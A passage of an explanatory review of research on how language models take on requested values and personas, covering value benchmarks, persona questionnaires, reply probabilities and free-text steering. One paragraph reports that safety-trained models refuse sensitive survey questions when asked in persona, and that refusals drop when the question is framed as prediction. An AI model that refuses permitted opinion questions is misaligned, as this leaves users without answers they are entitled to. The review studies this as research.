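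Each dilemma comes with 11 descriptions of a "Character A". One version of A puts colleagues' jobs first, for example, and another puts the customer's consent first. The model answers yes, no or ambiguous when asked whether A would find the action acceptable. This is the second of the three questions above, a prediction about someone else. When Lee and colleagues rephrased the question in the first person, accuracy fell significantly across the models, though they don't report the average drop in the main text.

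They also measured how far a description could move each model between two conflicting values. For example, on a scale from 0 (fully committed to safety) to 1 (fully committed to self-esteem), a model might start at 0.6 before it reads about any character. If the description of a safety-minded character moves it to 0.15, it has moved 0.45 out of a possible 0.6, so its steerability towards safety is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. For most pairs of values, steerability was higher in the third person.

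The first person worked better, however, for steering models towards safety and away from self-esteem. Lee and colleagues suggest that training had already emphasised safety, so asking about the model's own choice favoured safety, as the description did. If the cause were simply a general resistance to role-play, the first person should have weakened safety as well. The safety result fits better with an interaction between the requested value and the model's default profile, which a later section examines as a possible cause.

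*CLASH* also tested characters who hold two conflicting values equally strongly, which ValAct-15K does not. The correct answer for these characters is "ambiguous", which GPT-5 gave 24.1 per cent of the time and Claude-4-Sonnet 51.0 per cent. When the character saw both sides but gave one priority, both models were right about 95 per cent of the time. The questions were in the third person, so the models had this difficulty even without being asked to play the character. ValAct-15K's prompts avoid it by naming a single dominant value.

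A similar contrast between first and third person appears with political views. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reports how far a requested moral outlook moves models on a two-dimensional political map. A utilitarian outlook, which judges actions by their total consequences, moved them an average of 3.67 units in the first person and 5.37 in the third. But the test had no right answers, so a larger movement is not necessarily more faithful. Reversals of political position also rose in the third person, from 8 to 50 per cent on one dimension and from 17 to 42 per cent on the other.

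Safety training is another possible explanation. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) had models answer questions either as a person from a given country or by predicting how an average person there would answer. On sensitive questions, prediction led to fewer refusals and improved accuracy 2.6 times as much as the persona did. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 benefited most. Base models, which have not been trained to refuse, gained almost nothing. The predictions came closer to the country's average opinion but were less varied than real people's answers.

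This could explain a gap on topics like religion or sexuality, but it explains much less of the fall in ValAct-15K. *The Alignment Veto* found little difference between persona and prediction on harmless and moderately sensitive questions. A garden party with a bouncy castle is a harmless subject, and models don't usually refuse to discuss ambition, the value on which Gemini fell furthest.

None of the four models that Huang and colleagues compared is newer than 2025. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published the same comparison of Selection and Adoption for models released this year. The closest evidence is in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), which covers GPT-5.4 and three other models. For 13 combinations of language and country, the researchers compared each model's answers as a person from that country with its forecasts of how a respondent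 there would answer. They measured whether the model's answers shifted in the right direction for that country.

Forecasting did better in all 13 combinations for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 11 for a Qwen model, and in 7 for a Claude model, which is about what chance would give. For Britain, Canada and the United States, it raised GPT-5.4's alignment score by only 0.010 to 0.025. So the difference between forecasting and impersonating has not disappeared with newer models, but it varies a lot between them. A country is also a much vaguer guide to someone's values than the definitions in ValAct-15K.

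### When the role conflicts with the model's training

In most everyday advice, each of the four options is something a decent person might do. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses dilemmas in which this is not true. GPT-4o expanded each of about 8,000 one-sentence descriptions of people into a full profile with a matching situation. It then identified an ethical value at stake and derived a value for the role that directly opposed it. In one situation, a trade compliance officer has found a minor fault, and reporting it could delay an urgent shipment.

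The model, in role, has to choose between two actions and explain its choice. A judge model then sorts the answer by which side won and whether the explanation weighed the other side. The main score is the share of dilemmas in which the role's value won:

role share = (firm role choices + reluctant role choices) / all choices

Across nearly 24,000 dilemmas, the share in which a model sided with the role ranged from 12.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 58.5 per cent for GPT-4.1. It was below half for 12 of the 17 models. Making the dilemmas harder changed little. Qwen-2.5-72B, one of the four models in the ValAct-15K comparison, sided with the role in 15.7 per cent of cases, while picking at random between the two options would have given 50 per cent.

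These results are much lower than the Adoption scores in ValAct-15K, but they don't measure the same gap. Lai and colleagues did not ask the models to identify which action fitted the role, so there is no recognition score to compare them with. The answer key is also more open to dispute than the one in ValAct-15K, where the prompt names and defines the value. For example, a trade compliance officer's job is to enforce rules. GPT-4o gave her a value that conflicts with the ethical one because the design required a conflict, and a model that has her report the fault may be portraying her well.

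Lai and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on answers that followed the role, and both then chose the role's side more often. This doesn't necessarily show that the models became better at adopting values, because in dilemmas built this way a model can raise its score by learning to pick the less ethical action, whatever its role.

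## Do questionnaire answers given in role carry over to ordinary replies?

When a model fills in a values questionnaire as a person who prizes security, its answers usually fit together. For instance, it rates conformity high and adventure low. There is much less evidence that the same priorities would shape its advice to Mara. The closest comparison of questionnaire answers with ordinary replies found little agreement between them, but its personas were defined by age or political leaning, and no model was asked to hold a particular value.

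### Simulating a population

Yehudai and colleagues told seven open models, the newest from 2025, to be a person who cares greatly about one of Schwartz's ten values. Each model then answered the PVQ-40 and five questionnaires about behaviour and personality, 100 times for each value. Human samples include people with different priorities, so the researchers combined the answers into simulated populations before comparing them with real ones. The mix that came closest to the human results weighted each value by the share of people in whom it dominates. For people without a dominant value, it used answers the model gave without a value instruction.

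Their Values Similarity score compares a simulated population with a human one in three steps:

1. Calculate how strongly each pair of values correlates across the respondents.
2. Draw the ten values as points on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together. Human data produce roughly Schwartz's circle.
3. Shift, rotate and resize the model's map until it fits the human map as closely as possible, then measure the mismatch that remains, *d*, on a scale from 0 to 1.

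Values Similarity = 1 − *d*

With the best mix, scores (multiplied by 100) ranged from 76.8 for GPT-OSS-20B to 88.4 for Llama-3-70B and averaged 82.8. Giving all ten values equal shares still produced an average of 79.4, so the choice of mix made only a modest difference.

Rozen and colleagues' results include poor matches against which to judge a score of 80. They tested six models on a longer version of the PVQ, with 57 portraits and 19 values. Their human data came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The mismatch between the maps was 0.10 to 0.23 when the prompt included a phrase expressing one value, and 0.42 to 0.92 when the models received the questionnaire without a role. If the two papers scale their maps in the same way, these figures correspond to similarity scores of 77 to 90 with a requested value and 8 to 58 without one.

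Names, demographic details and short character sketches gave mismatches from 0.12 to 0.75. A value phrase was usually the best prompt. One exception was Gemma 2 27B, which in one of its two settings matched people slightly better with demographic details (a mismatch of 0.15) than with a value phrase (0.17).

Rozen and colleagues also looked at how requesting one value affected the ratings of the other 18. They lined up the results so that the requested value always came first, then averaged the ratings at each distance around the circle. In five of the six models, the ratings fell smoothly from the requested value to the opposite side and rose again on the way back, roughly following a sine wave. The prompt mentioned only one value, so the models must have supplied the rest of the pattern from training.

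A Lancaster University study by Hyland, Newsham and Prince, *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, also tested personas that reject a value. It gave GPT-4o-mini 20 personas, one for and one against each of the ten values, and had each persona fill in the 57-item questionnaire 300 times. Compared with a neutral persona, every persona scored higher on the value it favoured or lower on the value it rejected. As Schwartz's theory of opposing values predicts, the personas that rejected stimulation and self-direction answered much like those that favoured conformity, tradition and security.

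Security was an exception when Hyland and colleagues compared the personas with the median person in the human data. The persona that rejected security still scored above the median on personal security, and the persona that favoured security scored below it on the security of society. The persona that rejected achievement failed in a less obvious way. It gave nearly every portrait one of the lowest ratings, so it passed the comparison with the neutral persona because its achievement score had fallen, even though nearly all its other scores had fallen too.

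These results show that models have learned which values tend to go together. They are weaker evidence on whether a simulated population is as varied as a real one, because most of the variation comes from the different instructions. Two real people who care about security may disagree about religion, money and holidays, whereas a hundred answers to the same instruction differ only because the model samples its words partly at random.

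### Does the profile extend to behaviour?

Values help to predict what people do, so Yehudai and colleagues tested whether the links between values and behaviour in their simulated populations resembled those psychologists have found in people. The behaviour was either self-reported or a choice in a simple game, so the model was still answering closed questions.

For each questionnaire, the researchers made a table of the correlations between the ten values and each type of behaviour. One cell might show how universalism correlates with donating to environmental groups. They then compared the model's table with the human one, cell by cell:

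Behaviour Similarity = correlation between the model's cells and the matching human cells

The table below shows the results for the best population mix from the previous test, multiplied by 100.

| Questionnaire | What it asks | Average of seven models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired charity game | Whether to keep 15 shekels or give them away | 77.7 | 59.4 to 87.9 |
| Everyday behaviour | How often the respondent did 85 things in the past year | 72.5 | 60.1 to 78.5 |
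| Big Five personality traits | Agreement with 60 self-descriptions | 64.4 | 54.9 to 70.6 |
| Donation causes | Likelihood of giving to nine kinds of cause | 45.2 | 36.9 to 49.8 |
| Prosocialness | How often the respondent helps, shares and sympathises | 39.1 | −4.1 to 60.4 |

Almost all of these correlations are statistically significant. The charity game has the highest average but also the weakest human benchmark, because its human data come from only 46 business students in Israel. With so few people, each correlation in the human table has a standard error of about 0.15, so the pattern the models matched so well might look different in another group of students. The everyday-behaviour result is more reliable because its human data come from 1,857 people in four countries.

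Both similarity scores measure the pattern of the relationships but not their strength. Resizing the map removes differences in overall size, and the correlation between two tables doesn't change if every number in one of them is tripled. A model could therefore score 100 while making the link between universalism and environmental donations three times as strong as it is in people. A novelist might accept that exaggeration, but it would be unacceptable to a researcher who wanted to predict how much people donate.

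### A description or a completed questionnaire?

Yehudai and colleagues also compared their written descriptions with the indirect form of request, in which the model is given a completed PVQ. Across the behaviour questionnaires, the average similarity to people was 59.0 with the description and 41.5 with the completed PVQ. With both, it was 55.6, slightly worse than with the description alone.

The averages conceal a split between the models:

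| Model | Description in words | Completed PVQ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.6 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 62.9 | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.5 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 51.1 | 47.5 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.9 | 18.4 | 37.1 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 61.8 | 18.2 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.4 | 16.8 | 41.2 |

The two kinds of request worked about equally well for the top four models, with averages of 61.0 and 59.3, and combining them helped a little. The other three models got very little from the completed questionnaire, averaging 17.8. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that stronger models make better use of such indirect information. Qwen3-235B doesn't fit that conclusion, because it had the highest average in the main behaviour comparison but the lowest score here.

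Anyone who wants to give a model a user's own PVQ results should therefore test that model first, or turn the results into a description. Some models might do better with real people's answers, because the completed questionnaires came from models playing people with one dominant value, and any mistakes in those portrayals became part of the request.

### Are the models matching words?

Rozen and colleagues took their phrases from a different questionnaire than the one the models answered, but some of the wording still overlaps. One phrase for benevolence is "helping and caring for the wellbeing of those who are close", and the questionnaire the models answered includes a portrait of someone who thinks it important to take care of people they are close to. Mara's question about a job contains no such clue.

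Hyland and colleagues' prompt encourages this kind of matching. In it, they tell the model that it has a certain personality and ask how well each statement "reflects the personality style" it has been given. The model can answer by comparing two pieces of text, without working out what someone with that personality would say, so the task is close to recognition.

The persona descriptions in the Lancaster study also suggest that the name of a value can account for much of a prompt's effect. Hyland and colleagues chose three extra words for each persona automatically, using a dictionary database and a measure of word similarity, and some of the choices were odd. The persona that valued hedonism was "characterised by moral philosophy, ethical motive, sexual activity", and the one that rejected power by "weakness, knowledge, fairy". The hedonism persona still scored far above the neutral one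 on hedonism, presumably because the prompt also contained the word "hedonism".

Naming a value without defining it seems to work less well when the questions cover more topics. In a separate test, Yehudai and colleagues had models agree or disagree with statements about personality, religion, politics and ethics. When the request defined the value, answers for values on opposite sides of the circle correlated negatively, as expected. When the request gave just the name, this pattern appeared only partly.

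Word matching can't explain why the models give low ratings to values opposite the requested one, because they have to infer those ratings. But they could make that inference when rating a portrait and still not make it when giving advice.

The format of a questionnaire may also help a model answer consistently. Hyland and colleagues measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when scores on items about the same value rise and fall together from one run to the next. Before introducing any value personas, they gave GPT-4o-mini the 57 items in several formats. When all the items were in one prompt, 16 of the 19 values reached the accepted threshold of 0.6. When the items were in random order, 13 did, and when each item had its own prompt, none did.

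The result for separate prompts doesn't show that the model lacks clear priorities. A model has no memory of one prompt when it answers the next, so an unusually high rating on one security item can't carry over to another. Alpha would therefore be near zero even if the model's average ratings did reflect clear priorities. Still, the comparison shows that some of the consistency within a completed questionnaire arises because the model sees related items and its own earlier ratings together, and an ordinary request for advice contains neither.

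### From ratings to the probability of a reply

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tests the connection with ordinary replies more directly. The researchers, from Seoul National University, compared eight open models' default profiles on the PVQ with the probabilities that the same models assigned to prepared replies to everyday questions. (They did the same for personality traits.)

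The replies come from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real questions with five prepared replies to each. Some of the questions come from conversations with chatbots, and others from Reddit and the American advice column *Dear Abby*. In an earlier validation study, 681 people rated how closely these replies resembled their own thinking and filled in the PVQ-21. A reply received the label "security", for example, if people who cared more about security tended to find it more like their own thinking, with a correlation of at least 0.30. A reply could have several labels or none.

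The scoring relies on the way language models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these probabilities. Since the product soon becomes tiny, researchers add the logarithms instead:

log P(reply) = log P(first token) + log P(second token | first token) + …

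Each token's probability also depends on the question. Suppose a reply has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Its probability is 0.01, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 = −4.6. A more probable reply has a log-probability closer to zero. To score a value, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of the replies labelled with that value, first within each question and then across questions. They then ranked the ten scores to get the model's value profile in replies.

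Qwen2.5-72B shows how the profiles can differ. On the PVQ-40, hedonism tied for fourth place among its ten values and power came last. In its replies, hedonism came last with a score of −204.9, just below power at −198.2. Benevolence was near the top of both rankings. This model actually had the best agreement of the eight between the PVQ-40 and its replies, with a rank correlation of 0.72. (A rank correlation of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relationship.)

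On average, the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 had a correlation of 0.74 with each other, but the value rankings in the replies had a correlation of only 0.31 with the PVQ-40 and 0.28 with the PVQ-21. For Qwen3-30B, the correlation between replies and the PVQ-40 was −0.08, so its questionnaire answers were not useful for predicting which values its replies favoured.

The figure of 0.31 depends partly on the scoring method, because total log-probabilities penalise long replies. When the researchers used the average log-probability per token instead, agreement with the PVQ-40 fell from 0.31 to −0.04, and agreement with the PVQ-21 fell from 0.28 to −0.16. Both methods indicate that questionnaire answers and replies disagree, but neither gives a dependable estimate of how much.

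In all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than on the PVQ-40, and hedonism ranked lower. This consistent difference across four model families could reflect a shared tendency. It could also come from the prepared texts, if the hedonistic replies are longer or more oddly phrased than the others.

### How good are the labels on the replies?

Low agreement would be unsurprising if the labels were largely random, and some of them may be. About 46 people rated each reply. If a value had no connection with a reply, a sample of that size would still produce a correlation of 0.30 or more about 2 per cent of the time. There are 5,200 combinations of reply and value, so chance alone could produce roughly 110 labels, compared with 286 in the dataset.

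The researchers derived the labels from half of the raters and tested whether those labels explained the other half's ratings. The labels accounted for 8.4 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 2.3 per cent for random labels. They accounted for 2.2 per cent of the variation in the models' log-probabilities, no better than random. So the labels contain information about values that the models' probabilities didn't reflect.

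The PVQ-40 gives a very different picture. There, the value that an item measures accounted for 52.6 per cent of the variation in the models' ratings, compared with 23.1 per cent for random labels. (The random figure is higher because the questionnaire has only 40 items to divide among ten values.)

Even in people, questionnaire answers were only weakly related to ratings of individual replies. Participants gave higher ratings to replies that suited their PVQ-21 profile, but the correlation was only 0.06 after the researchers allowed for differences between replies and between each person's ratings of different questions. Participants also only judged replies they were shown. Nobody measured what they would have written themselves, so we can't use the human results to judge how closely a model's questionnaire answers should match its replies.

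### What gives a questionnaire item away?

The researchers attribute the disagreement to questionnaire items making their purpose obvious. To test this, they showed seven models an item and the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true matches the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

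| Text | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| PVQ-40 | 0.69 |
| PVQ-21 | 0.72 |
| 44-item personality questionnaire | 0.83 |
| 10-item personality questionnaire | 0.80 |
| Realistic questions and replies | 0.09 |

A model that always answered "yes" would score about 0.18 on the PVQ-40 and about 0.1 on the realistic replies, where true matches are rarer. The models therefore recognised most questionnaire items but did no better on the replies than if they had always answered "yes".

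This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that models picked the action expressing a named value 88.7 per cent of the time. The results probably differ because the two studies labelled their examples differently. Huang and colleagues' actions came from models told to express a particular value. In Value Portrait, a reply counts as an example of power if power-minded people identified with it, and they may have done so for reasons a reader couldn't find in the text. People didn't attempt the recognition task, so it is unclear whether they would do better than the models.

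The researchers then reworded the questionnaire items to hide what each one measures. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". If obvious wording had caused the consistent ratings, the disguised items should get less consistent ones.

When the personality items were disguised, the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49.2 to 24.1 per cent, with a drop in all eight models. For values, the share fell from 52.6 to 43.2 per cent, with a drop in only five of the eight models, and the change was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078). The disguise was also less effective for values. Models' F1 on the PVQ-40 fell from 0.70 to 0.63, so they could still identify most of the rewritten items. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that obvious wording matters in personality questionnaires, but only weak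 evidence that it matters in the PVQ.

Another hint comes from comparing four base models, trained only to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. On the original PVQ-40, the further training raised the share of variation explained by the value from 41.7 to 61.3 per cent. On the rewritten items, the share barely changed, from 45.3 to 44.7 per cent. Instruction training may teach models to respond consistently when they can tell what an item is about. The effect was smaller for the rewritten items in all four pairs, but with so few pairs even a unanimous result gives a *p*-value of 0.0625.

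### Personas that change the ratings but not the replies

So far this comparison concerns the models' default profiles. In the part closest to role-play, the researchers gave seven models demographic personas, such as being male, over 80 or politically left-wing, and recorded how the scores for the ten values changed on the questionnaires and in the replies. They compared these changes with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey.

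The measure was cosine similarity, which treats a change in ten values as an arrow and compares the directions of two arrows. A result of 1 means the model changed in the same direction as the human group, 0 means the directions were unrelated, and −1 means they were opposite.

| Persona | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Prepared replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
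| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

On the PVQ-40, the personas generally changed the ratings in the right direction, especially for age and politics. In the replies, the average was close to zero. Counting each value separately, the scores moved in the same direction as the human group in 62 of 80 cases on the PVQ-40, but in 40 of 80 in the replies, the number expected from guessing.

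The researchers conclude that the changes in the replies have no coherent direction, but the table suggests a pattern. The results for men and women are nearly equal and opposite (−0.59 and 0.62), as are those for right and left (−0.69 and 0.65). If the survey differences are measured from the overall average, men and women differ from it in opposite directions, so both the male and the female persona moved the replies towards women's priorities. On that reading, both political personas also moved them towards the left, and both educational personas towards the priorities of graduates.

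A possible explanation is that adding any persona changes the probabilities in much the same way, perhaps by changing the likely style or length of the reply. This shared effect could hide a smaller one that depends on who the persona is. Subtracting the male persona's scores from the female persona's would test this, because it would cancel whatever the two have in common. The average of −0.03 can't settle the matter, because opposite results cancel out in an average.

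Relative to the normal spread between a model's ten values, the personas changed the questionnaire scores by about 0.7, whereas the real groups differed by 0.2. The models therefore exaggerated the differences between groups more than threefold, even where they got the direction right. Yehudai and colleagues' similarity scores would not detect this exaggeration.

### Would a stated value do better?

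None of the personas in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* included the person's values. A model could therefore fail either to infer a group's typical priorities or to apply them. The PVQ-40 results suggest that models usually infer correctly how priorities differ by age, but these differences are small in humans and would be hard to detect in the replies. Some values have very few usable questions, with only nine for self-direction.

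A direct request such as "you greatly value security" should have a much stronger effect than a demographic persona because the model doesn't have to infer the value. It might therefore change ordinary replies even though the personas did not. But it would also share more words with the questionnaire, so the questionnaire could overstate the model's success even more than it does for personas.

Existing materials would allow a direct test. A researcher could give a model each of Yehudai and colleagues' ten value descriptions in turn, followed by the Value Portrait questions. If the descriptions work, the replies labelled "security" should be more probable under the security description than under the other nine. Comparing the ten descriptions would remove any change that they all cause. The same model could also fill in the PVQ-40, which would show how much of the effect on its ratings carries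 over to its replies.

Such a test would still depend on replies that someone else prepared. To see how natural the prepared replies were, the Seoul researchers had each model write ten replies of its own to every question, then ranked all 15, including the five prepared ones, by probability. Across all the models, the most probable prepared reply typically ranked fourth. For Qwen2.5-72B and both Gemma models, it typically ranked tenth or eleventh, so these models would usually have written something else. Asking a model to value security might make a cautious prepared reply more probable but still leave it far less probable than the model's usual advice.

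The method also needs the probability of every token in a reply, which developers of closed models don't always provide. All eight models in the comparison were open, and so were the seven that Yehudai and colleagues tested. To study most of the chatbots that people like Mara consult, outside researchers have to read what the model writes.

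## Can models write free text that fits a requested profile?

A language model told to speak for a value usually writes text that expresses more of it than its ordinary replies do, and a reader can often tell which value the request named. There is much less evidence that the model writes what people who hold the value would write. Published results seem to conflict partly because researchers apply three different standards to the text:

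- It expresses more of the requested value than the model's text did without the request.
- A reader or judge model can tell from the text which value the request named.
- It resembles what real people with the requested profile would write or agree with.

An invented example shows how much these standards can differ. Suppose the request describes someone who cares a great deal about security and almost as much about the people close to her (benevolence). Mara asks again whether to leave the council for the start-up. Without the request, the model writes, "It could be a great move. Talk it over with your family, and ask what happens after the first year." With the request, it writes, "Never give up a permanent post. Get every promise in writing and assume the start-up will fail." A real woman with this profile might answer, "I'd stay. My mother and my son both rely on my pay."

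A judge rates how strongly each text expresses the two values, from 1 to 6:

| Text | Security | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the request | 3 | 4 |
| Model with the request | 6 | 1 |
| Average of real people with this profile | 5 | 4 |

The request doubled the security rating, and most readers would name security as the main value. But because the model exaggerated security and dropped the other value, its ratings differ from those of the people it was supposed to resemble by 4 points in total, compared with 2 points for its ordinary reply.

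### More of the value than before

The broadest test of free text comes from Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 36 kinds of situation in which two of Schwartz's values conflict. In one, which sets power against universalism, an upstream country plans a dam or similar project that would strengthen its control of the region but devastate the countries downstream.

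A neutral prompt asks what the people involved should do and why. Two other prompts ask for advice from a persona on one side of the conflict. For the dam, these are a national strategist who wants to maximise state power and an international environmentalist who wants ecological justice. GPT-4o then rated, from 1 to 6, how much the author of each reply resembled someone for whom a particular value is a core principle. To allow for differences in style between models, the researchers centred the ratings:

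centred score = average rating for a value under one prompt − the model's average rating across all its scenario replies

A score of 0 therefore means that the value is at the model's own average. Across all models and values, the mean score was 1.684 when the persona supported the value and −0.780 when it supported the competing value, a difference of 2.46 points, or about half the length of the scale. Because every rating lies between 1 and 6, these means imply that the original ratings averaged between about 4.6 and 5.4 with the supporting persona, and between about 2.1 and 2.9 with the opposing one.

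In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, replies scored highest with the supporting persona, second with the neutral prompt and lowest with the opposing persona. Four of the seven exceptions involved universalism, and in those four the neutral replies already scored between 1.90 and 2.09, which left the supporting persona little room to raise them. A small gain can therefore mean that a model already expresses the value strongly, not that it failed to follow the request.

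The descriptions of the personas come close to naming the value. In a second test, with GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, the prompt named and defined the value and told the model to act as someone governed by "a single supreme principle". The requested value ranked first of the ten in all 20 combinations of model and value, though it had already ranked first in two of them. For GPT-5.2, hedonism went from last to first. This shows that a model can make one value dominant when told to, but the instruction rules out profiles that give several values moderate importance, as most people's do.

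A much weaker model also responds to a milder request. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, had Wizard-Vicuna-13B continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. One prompt asked only for a short response, and the other asked for a short response that aligns with a named value. A classifier (a small model trained to detect values in text) checked for the value in the last two turns of each dialogue, and then in the last turn together with the new reply. For each value, the researchers counted the dialogues that gained it, kept it, lost it or never had it:

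score = gained + kept − lost − 0.5 × never had it

For self-direction, the ordinary prompt scored 175 + 192 − 118 − 0.5 × 515 = −8.5. Abbo and Belpaeme rescale these totals so that the lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 1, which turns −8.5 into 0.39. Naming the value raised the score to 0.85. The average across all ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83.

Adding the gained and kept counts gives a simpler measure, the share of replies in which the classifier found the value:

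| Value | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that names the value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 36.7% | 84.2% |
| Achievement | 53.5% | 92.5% |
| Security | 52.9% | 87.6% |
| Power | 61.6% | 85.6% |
| Universalism | 78.9% | 92.5% |
| Conformity | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Average of all ten values | 54.6% | 81.8% |

The percentages for the ordinary prompt are surprisingly high, averaging 54.6 per cent. The classifier found five or six of the ten values in a typical short reply, although nobody had asked for any. Some of these values may have come from the other speaker's last turn. The classifier also makes many mistakes, with an average F1 of 0.66 on texts with known labels.

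The increase is probably real, because the same classifier scored both prompts and the rise was large for most values. However, the model could name the value in its reply, which might have made detection easier. A reply that counts as expressing security might also count as expressing several other values.

Neither study checked the rest of the profile in each reply. In one, GPT-4o rated only the two values in conflict, and in the other, Abbo and Belpaeme scored only the value they had requested. A model that became more conformist or less kind when asked to express security would have passed both tests.

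### Can a reader tell which value the model was expressing?

A persona can strengthen a value in a model's text and still leave it weak. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a persona that supported power raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for power from −1.95 to −0.42, a clear gain that still left it below the model's own average. On the original scale, the final score corresponds to a rating between about 2.6 and 3.4, where 3 means "a little like such a person". The same kind of persona raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score from −1.41 to 2.42, or at least 5.5 on the original scale. A reader would probably recognise from Gemini's text that its author values power, but might not recognise this from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

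Such ratings depend on the judge, so Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4o by having three undergraduates rate 150 of the replies. On average, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.748 with each student's, and the students' ratings correlated at 0.760 with one another's. GPT-4o therefore agreed with a student about as well as two students agreed with each other. But correlation doesn't detect a constant difference between raters, such as one scoring every reply a point higher than another.

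In a stricter test, the reader isn't told which value was requested and has to infer it from the text. The workshop paper *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations* uses two copies of the same model for this. The first copy describes a value as it might appear in one of four kinds of relationship: sharing within a close group, taking equal turns, following a hierarchy, or trading. The second copy tries to infer the value from that description.

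Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral models all recognised the values well. They had the most trouble with self-enhancement (power and achievement), especially in close groups that share what they have. A likely reason is that personal ambition is hard to describe in a setting where people don't compete, so the setting itself suggests benevolence.

The test is easier to pass when the reader is a copy of the model that wrote the text. Both copies learned the same associations, so if the writer expresses power through talk of influential friends, the reader will probably identify that value. It could do so every time from a stereotype that no ambitious person would recognise. A different model would be a more independent reader, and people would be better still, particularly those who hold the value themselves.

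### Do people who hold the value agree with the text?

The prepared replies in *Value Portrait* (2025), described in the previous section, took their current form because an earlier attempt to write replies for particular values failed. Han, Choi and colleagues first told GPT-4o that it was a person deeply guided by one value, and gave it the value's name and definition. GPT-4o had to answer questions in 10 to 30 words without naming the value or quoting the definition. People then rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, as they did for the finished dataset.

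A reply counted as a success if its ratings had a statistically significant correlation above 0.30 with how much the raters cared about the requested value. Only 9 of the 80 replies (11.25 per cent) succeeded. Of the 80 replies, 47 had a correlation of that size with at least one value, but often not the requested one. The researchers gave up on this method and asked GPT-4o for five different viewpoints on each question, without mentioning values. About 70 per cent of the new replies correlated with at least one value.

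When told to value power and asked what to do about loneliness, GPT-4o recommended making connections in "influential circles" and gaining recognition to improve one's social standing. Han and colleagues found this reply forced and exaggerated. A reply from the second method suggested getting back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. It never mentions status, but its ratings correlated with power at 0.37 and with achievement at 0.49.

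The researchers conclude that models can recognise how a text expresses a value on the surface, but struggle to write the way people who hold that value would. The exaggerated reply about loneliness fits this explanation. However, they didn't test whether GPT-4o could recognise the values in the same 80 replies, so the result does not show a recognition-generation gap in the sense used here.

The 11.25 per cent is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In the finished dataset, 549 of the 5,200 combinations of reply and value (10.6 per cent) have a significant correlation stronger than 0.30, positive or negative. If about half are positive, we would expect about four successes in 80 replies even if GPT-4o had ignored the requested value. GPT-4o had nine, so the request may have doubled the success rate, but with numbers this small, much of the difference could be luck.

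Texts with existing value labels failed this test about as often as the texts GPT-4o wrote to express a value. Han and colleagues took 20 texts each from ValueNet, which crowd workers had labelled, and FULCRA, which has automatic labels. Forty people responded to each text. Their responses correlated with the labelled value for only one ValueNet text and two FULCRA texts. This suggests that GPT-4o's failures reflect a demanding standard as much as poor writing.

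One reason is that a correlation requires people's ratings to differ. If someone asks how to help a sick friend, a reply that offers to cook for her expresses benevolence, and a benevolent person might well write it. But if nearly everyone rates it as similar to their own thinking, the reply fails because the ratings can't separate those who value benevolence most from the rest.

The fixed threshold also excludes some replies that most readers would accept. Someone asked Value Portrait's source chatbot how to deal with boredom without impulse spending, and the prepared reply suggests urban exploration, photography challenges and geocaching. The reply seems to express stimulation, but its correlation with stimulation was 0.275, just below the threshold of 0.30, while its correlation with hedonism was 0.345. With about 46 raters, even a reply whose true correlation was 0.30 would pass only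 about half the time.

Matches with more than one value are also common. A reply to a man who cooks vegetarian meals suggested that his wife should respect his limits or do more of the cooking. It correlated with both power (0.35) and benevolence (0.32), which are on opposing sides of the circle. The official PVQ-21 items each correlated with an average of 2.62 values in this sample, so a match with a second value is not necessarily a mistake by the writer.

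A human comparison would help show whether GPT-4o writes poorly or the test is difficult. Researchers could ask people who value power highly to answer the loneliness question in their own words, and then have other people rate those answers in the same way. If half of the human answers correlated with power, GPT-4o's 11 per cent would be a serious failure, but if only 15 per cent did, it would be close to the best result anyone could expect.

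### What would a person with these values choose to do?

Agreeing with a text is easier than writing one, so what people write themselves is a closer comparison. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 176 people to imagine a room containing 25 or 32 household objects and invent at least three tasks to pass the time, each with a title, a goal and a scoring system. The participants also filled in the PVQ-21 and a questionnaire about their thinking style.

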